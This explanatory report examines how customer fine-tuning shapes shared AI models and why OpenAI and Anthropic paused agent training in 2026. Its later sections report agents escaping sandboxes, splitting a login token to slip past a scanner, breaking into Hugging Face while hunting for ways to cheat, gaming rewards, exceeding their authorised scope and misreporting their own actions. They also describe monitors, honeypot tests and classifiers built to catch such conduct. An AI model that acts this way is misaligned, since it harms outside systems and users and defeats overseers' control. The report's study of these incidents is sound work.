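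The customer must also repeat the training when it switches to a new base model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned model would be wasted when OpenAI retired its base model. OpenAI keeps fine-tuned models running until it retires the base model, and may sell some customers dedicated capacity for longer, but after that the customer loses the weights that contain its rule.

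A customer that switches to a new model can keep its tasks, tools and grader. Hang says the customer can select the new model from a menu and start the same training again. But a more capable model may find flaws in the grader that the old one missed. Mako's staff had to read their agent's attempts by hand and found seven ways it cheated, such as writing code that did nothing. A retailer would have to check for new ways around its refund limit each time it switched models.

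Agents may make fine-tuning cheaper. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines had its new model, Inkling 2 Small, fine-tune a small Qwen model. Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected errors in 4 hours and 17 minutes, at a cost of $426. Thinking Machines says the trained model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower than the original's. If this also works for training agents to follow a company's rules, customers could afford to retrain their agents with every new base model.

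### How customers' work can reach a shared model

A developer can use a customer's examples in training the shared model if the customer agrees to share them. OpenAI charges customers less to use their fine-tuned model if they share the data before the fine-tuning job starts. The retailer's examples would show OpenAI which refunds need approval, and OpenAI could create similar tasks with different limits for its own training. Whether it has done this for any customer isn't public.

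Graders are easier to keep private. If the retailer runs its grader on its own servers, OpenAI needs only the score, not the rule that produced it. Nova Forge also allows this. Companies with sensitive rules have the most reason to do it, so developers may again learn least from their most cautious customers.

OpenAI is also closing its Evals platform, where customers build and run their own tests. Existing tests were to become read-only on 31 October 2026, and the platform is due to close on 30 November. Customers can still write private tests with other software, but they lose one convenient place to run tests they might share with OpenAI.

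A developer can learn from a customer's fine-tuning without using the customer's data. OpenAI's staff spent much of their time with Mako working on its reward function. They could use what they learned about how Mako's agent cheated to write better graders for OpenAI's own models. Zi and Hang don't say that this happened.

Demand for customisation can also influence the shared model. Thinking Machines concentrated on making Inkling 2 Small easier to customise and tested it on scenarios based on customers' needs. On an investment analysis task, it took 75 training steps to reach the level its predecessor had reached after 200, according to 凤凰网. The company also emphasised long autonomous tasks when it trained the model. However, the demand concerned what customers could teach the model, and 凤凰网 doesn't connect it with restrictions on agents.

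The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI could have a larger effect. Tessl argues that companies have less need to fine-tune because newer models are better. If so, the retailer would give the shared model its refund rule as an instruction and rely on the model to follow it. A developer that stops offering fine-tuning would then have more reason to train the shared model to follow companies' rules, because customers have fewer alternatives.

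### Composer 2, a customer's model that became a shared one

A company can also start from a model with public weights and train it without involving the original developer. Cursor built its coding agent Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. Cursor first continued pre-training the model, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on a wide range of coding tasks.

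Cursor trained the model mainly for skill. It found that the model's best result among several attempts improved along with its average result, which suggests that training extended what the model could do rather than only making it produce its existing good solutions more often. In later stages, Cursor gave the model more of the harder tasks. It measured progress partly with CursorBench, which uses coding sessions from Cursor's own engineers. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench.

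Cursor also rewarded Composer for good coding style and communication, and penalised it for leaving items unfinished on to-do lists it had created. When Composer began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, Cursor adjusted the rewards. Cursor's examples of these rewards don't include one for getting permission before a risky action.

One of Cursor's penalties could affect how often an agent asks. It grows with the effort x that the agent spends, a weighted total that includes tokens, tool calls and turns:

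C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

The constants k and q determine how quickly the curve flattens. With k = 1 and q = 2, values invented for simple arithmetic, the penalty is x/(1 + x). If a request for permission adds one unit of effort, it adds 0.17 points to the penalty on a job that would otherwise take one unit, but only 0.002 points on a job that would take 20. Cursor designed the penalty to make Composer quick on easy tasks while letting it work longer on hard ones. As a side effect, the agent could learn to ask less on short jobs, while the penalty hardly discourages questions on long ones.

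Composer 2 is a custom model from the point of view of Kimi's developer, but Cursor sells it to many customers of its own. Those customers share the model, and each company's approval gates stay in its own settings.

This arrangement doesn't automatically change Kimi's original weights. Kimi's developer could still use Cursor's published methods, including the way Cursor handles long tasks, to train its next model. Cursor's customers might then influence a model they have never used, but only through a general training method that doesn't reflect any one customer's restrictions.

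## What interrupted agent training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their agent training in 2026, and both have published unusually detailed accounts of why. Customers' caution is one of the possible causes.

### OpenAI's internal long-horizon model

Around May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and its staff began using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission to GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission.

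In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. An approval gate that examines one action at a time could easily miss this, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI withdrew the model, turned these failures into tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. Because its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, OpenAI also trained this one to remember them. By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, though OpenAI didn't publish how long it had been withdrawn. The restriction in this case was OpenAI's own sandbox, and the model's escape from it led to new training before any customer could use the model.

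### The July incident and the two-week pause

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards in its products to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI traced the breach to its agents on 20 July and shut down the container service it used for training the same day, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, which is 39 days if the hold began with the shutdown. OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold after that.

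OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that Astra might have critical cybersecurity skills. OpenAI later presented the pause as an application of its own safety commitment. Neither explanation mentions customers' restrictions.

The new safeguards also increase the computation needed for training. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning that involves tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models being monitored. The same amount of computation would therefore produce about 17% fewer attempts.

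OpenAI's investigation suggested that impossible tasks had contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An agent that earns points only for solving a task gains nothing by stopping. OpenAI therefore announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was expanding its use of graders that also reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

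How well this works depends on how often cheating succeeds. Suppose an agent believes a task is broken with probability b. If the task works, the agent has a 60% chance of solving it and earning 1 point. If the task is broken, the agent can cheat, which earns 1 point with probability h. A grader that gives s points for stopping at a broken task makes stopping the better choice when

bs > 0.6(1 − b) + bh.

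Without a reward for stopping, the agent never does better by stopping. With a reward of half a point and a grader that misses one cheat in ten, the agent does better by stopping if it is more than 60% sure the task is broken. If the grader misses half of the cheats, the agent never does better by stopping, even with that reward. OpenAI would therefore need both a reward for stopping and better detection of cheating, and it reports working on both.

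OpenAI is also developing training environments in which an agent has to keep to its original task and permissions during long jobs, even if it finds exposed passwords or other agents encourage it to go beyond them. OpenAI didn't abandon long-horizon training after the incident, but the incident delayed it and changed some of what it teaches.

### How Astra did on the test built after the incident

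After the incident, OpenAI built the test mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been taking in July. Each task gives the agent a program to attack and places a realistic internal server off limits. The server is a honeypot, a deliberate trap with a weakness that lets the agent steal the answer. Two days before publishing the 48% figure, OpenAI had given 56% for Sol, perhaps from a different set of runs.

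If Astra had no failures in 500 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's safety document six days after launch. Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible, so it may have behaved better in the test than it would in real work. It did attack outside targets in some of the AI Security Institute's simulated exercises.

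According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software alone could reduce the tendency to attack the forbidden server in its test by a factor of more than 100. That would bring Sol's rate from 48% to below half a percent. As with the automatic reviewer, a company using Sol through the normal product would then have little reason to ask for different weights. OpenAI had more reason to change them because its own researchers were running models without most of that protection.

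### The training environments that Anthropic paused

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside evaluator's test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. In response, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

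By 31 August most of this training had resumed. Anthropic had added a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape an environment, and had adjusted it for training so that models wouldn't learn to evade it. Some environments remained paused until staff could check them by hand, and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

Anthropic had already interrupted training work twice that year. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned, and it added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in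 use and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairing them. The freeze applied to changes, so training itself may have continued.

That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The desire for immediate sales is unlikely to explain these changes by itself, but concern about theft of the company's model or customers' data might.

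Anthropic then tested whether faulty environments could cause behaviour like that in the summer's incidents. It trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that bad training tasks can make an agent dangerous, but it comes only from simulations, and Anthropic doesn't claim that these tasks are the only cause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also identified its training environments as a source of the problem. Both developers therefore had a technical reason to stop and repair these environments, whatever their customers thought.

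### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

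OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

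OpenAI's published changes concern the systems around the model more than its rewards. But OpenAI now trains models without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is the kind of restriction that a bank puts on Codex, and it could change what agents learn. For example, an agent that needs to practice browsing would have to use stored or simulated websites.

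Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* relays the Associated Press's account, which placed the pause amid growing reports of agents behaving unpredictably. Those reports may have made OpenAI more cautious about resuming, but they explain the start of the pause less well, since OpenAI dates it to the day of the escape.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

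On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had meant the model to handle more complex tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. But it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope or tell users accurately what it had done. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. The 20 September incident involved a different model.

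These faults may be related. Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles can also teach it to get past restrictions, unless the grader distinguishes between the two. An agent should usually work around a missing file, but usually not a refused login. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain acknowledged the balance was difficult.

After GPT-6.1 Astra failed an internal test, OpenAI planned to find the cause of the problems, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The failed test therefore delayed a more autonomous product and led OpenAI to plan more training in restraint.

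Customers are also most likely to have mattered in this case. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users (The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*). A company that had just given an agent access to its email and files would be unlikely to want a model that ignores permissions and misreports its actions. OpenAI may have shelved the model partly to keep such companies as customers, though Jain didn't mention any customer objecting.

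### What customers did

Neither developer attributes its pauses to a customer that complained or refused to buy. It is unclear whether any large customer suspended a contract, added conditions to its purchases or received new terms from an insurer because of the incidents. Companies usually keep such arrangements private, and a bank might also postpone a purchase without outsiders knowing.

At first, customers had little direct reason to act, because the July incident didn't affect their data or OpenAI's products. They had more reason after OpenAI disclosed that it had found over 50 cases in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing sites. By late October, it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations aren't necessarily customers, but they may well reconsider what they let agents do.

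The business customers quoted in Astra's launch announcement mostly praised its abilities. Jane Street, a trading firm, said the code Astra wrote needed less reworking. Harvey, which makes legal software, liked how it handled documents and unsupported assumptions, and the coding company Cognition praised its computer use. None of them mentioned permissions, although OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model in the same announcement. OpenAI chose the quotations, so they are better evidence of what it thought would sell the model than of what these customers cared about.

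The seller, not the customer, ended one large contract, in a dispute that had nothing to do with agents escaping their limits. In August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, the code editor, with a proposed date of 12 November. SpaceX had bought Cursor's maker, and OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms (The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026)).

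### Incidents or fear of losing customers

Incidents and internal tests may have led developers to pause training, which customers' restrictions had not done. Alternatively, developers may have paused because they feared losing customers, attracting regulators or frightening investors. Comparing when they paused with when customers learned of the problems helps to distinguish these explanations, because customers can't react to a problem they haven't heard about.

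| What the developer did | When it acted | When the public learned of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model | Several weeks before 20 July, at the latest | 20 July |
| OpenAI shut down its training service | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI its own part on 21 July |
| OpenAI began its September pause | 20 September | 25 September |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | 28 September |

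In these cases OpenAI acted before customers could have responded to what it had found, though it could have foreseen their response. Its agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster in July, and OpenAI would have needed to regain control of its computers even if it had no customers. I think the incidents are clearly the better explanation for when training stopped.

Commercial fears could explain more of what came next, such as how much OpenAI changed and why it gave up a planned product. Anthropic described its paused environments eight weeks before it filed the prospectus for its share offering, so it had a reason to reassure investors at the time. A wish to reassure them doesn't explain why it had discarded three days of training in February. No public document connects either company's pauses to a share offering.

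Most of the legal pressure came after the decisions. By 1 October, the day training resumed, the safety group LASST had sued OpenAI over the July incident (Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face*). Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Lawmakers were also pressing developers to slow down, but President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". OpenAI may have hoped to avoid stricter rules later, but federal regulators gave it little immediate reason to stop.

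Customers may have had more influence on when training resumed than on why it paused. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts would last (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A developer that stops training risks losing customers to a rival with a more capable agent, so customer demand could have shortened the pauses even if it didn't cause them.
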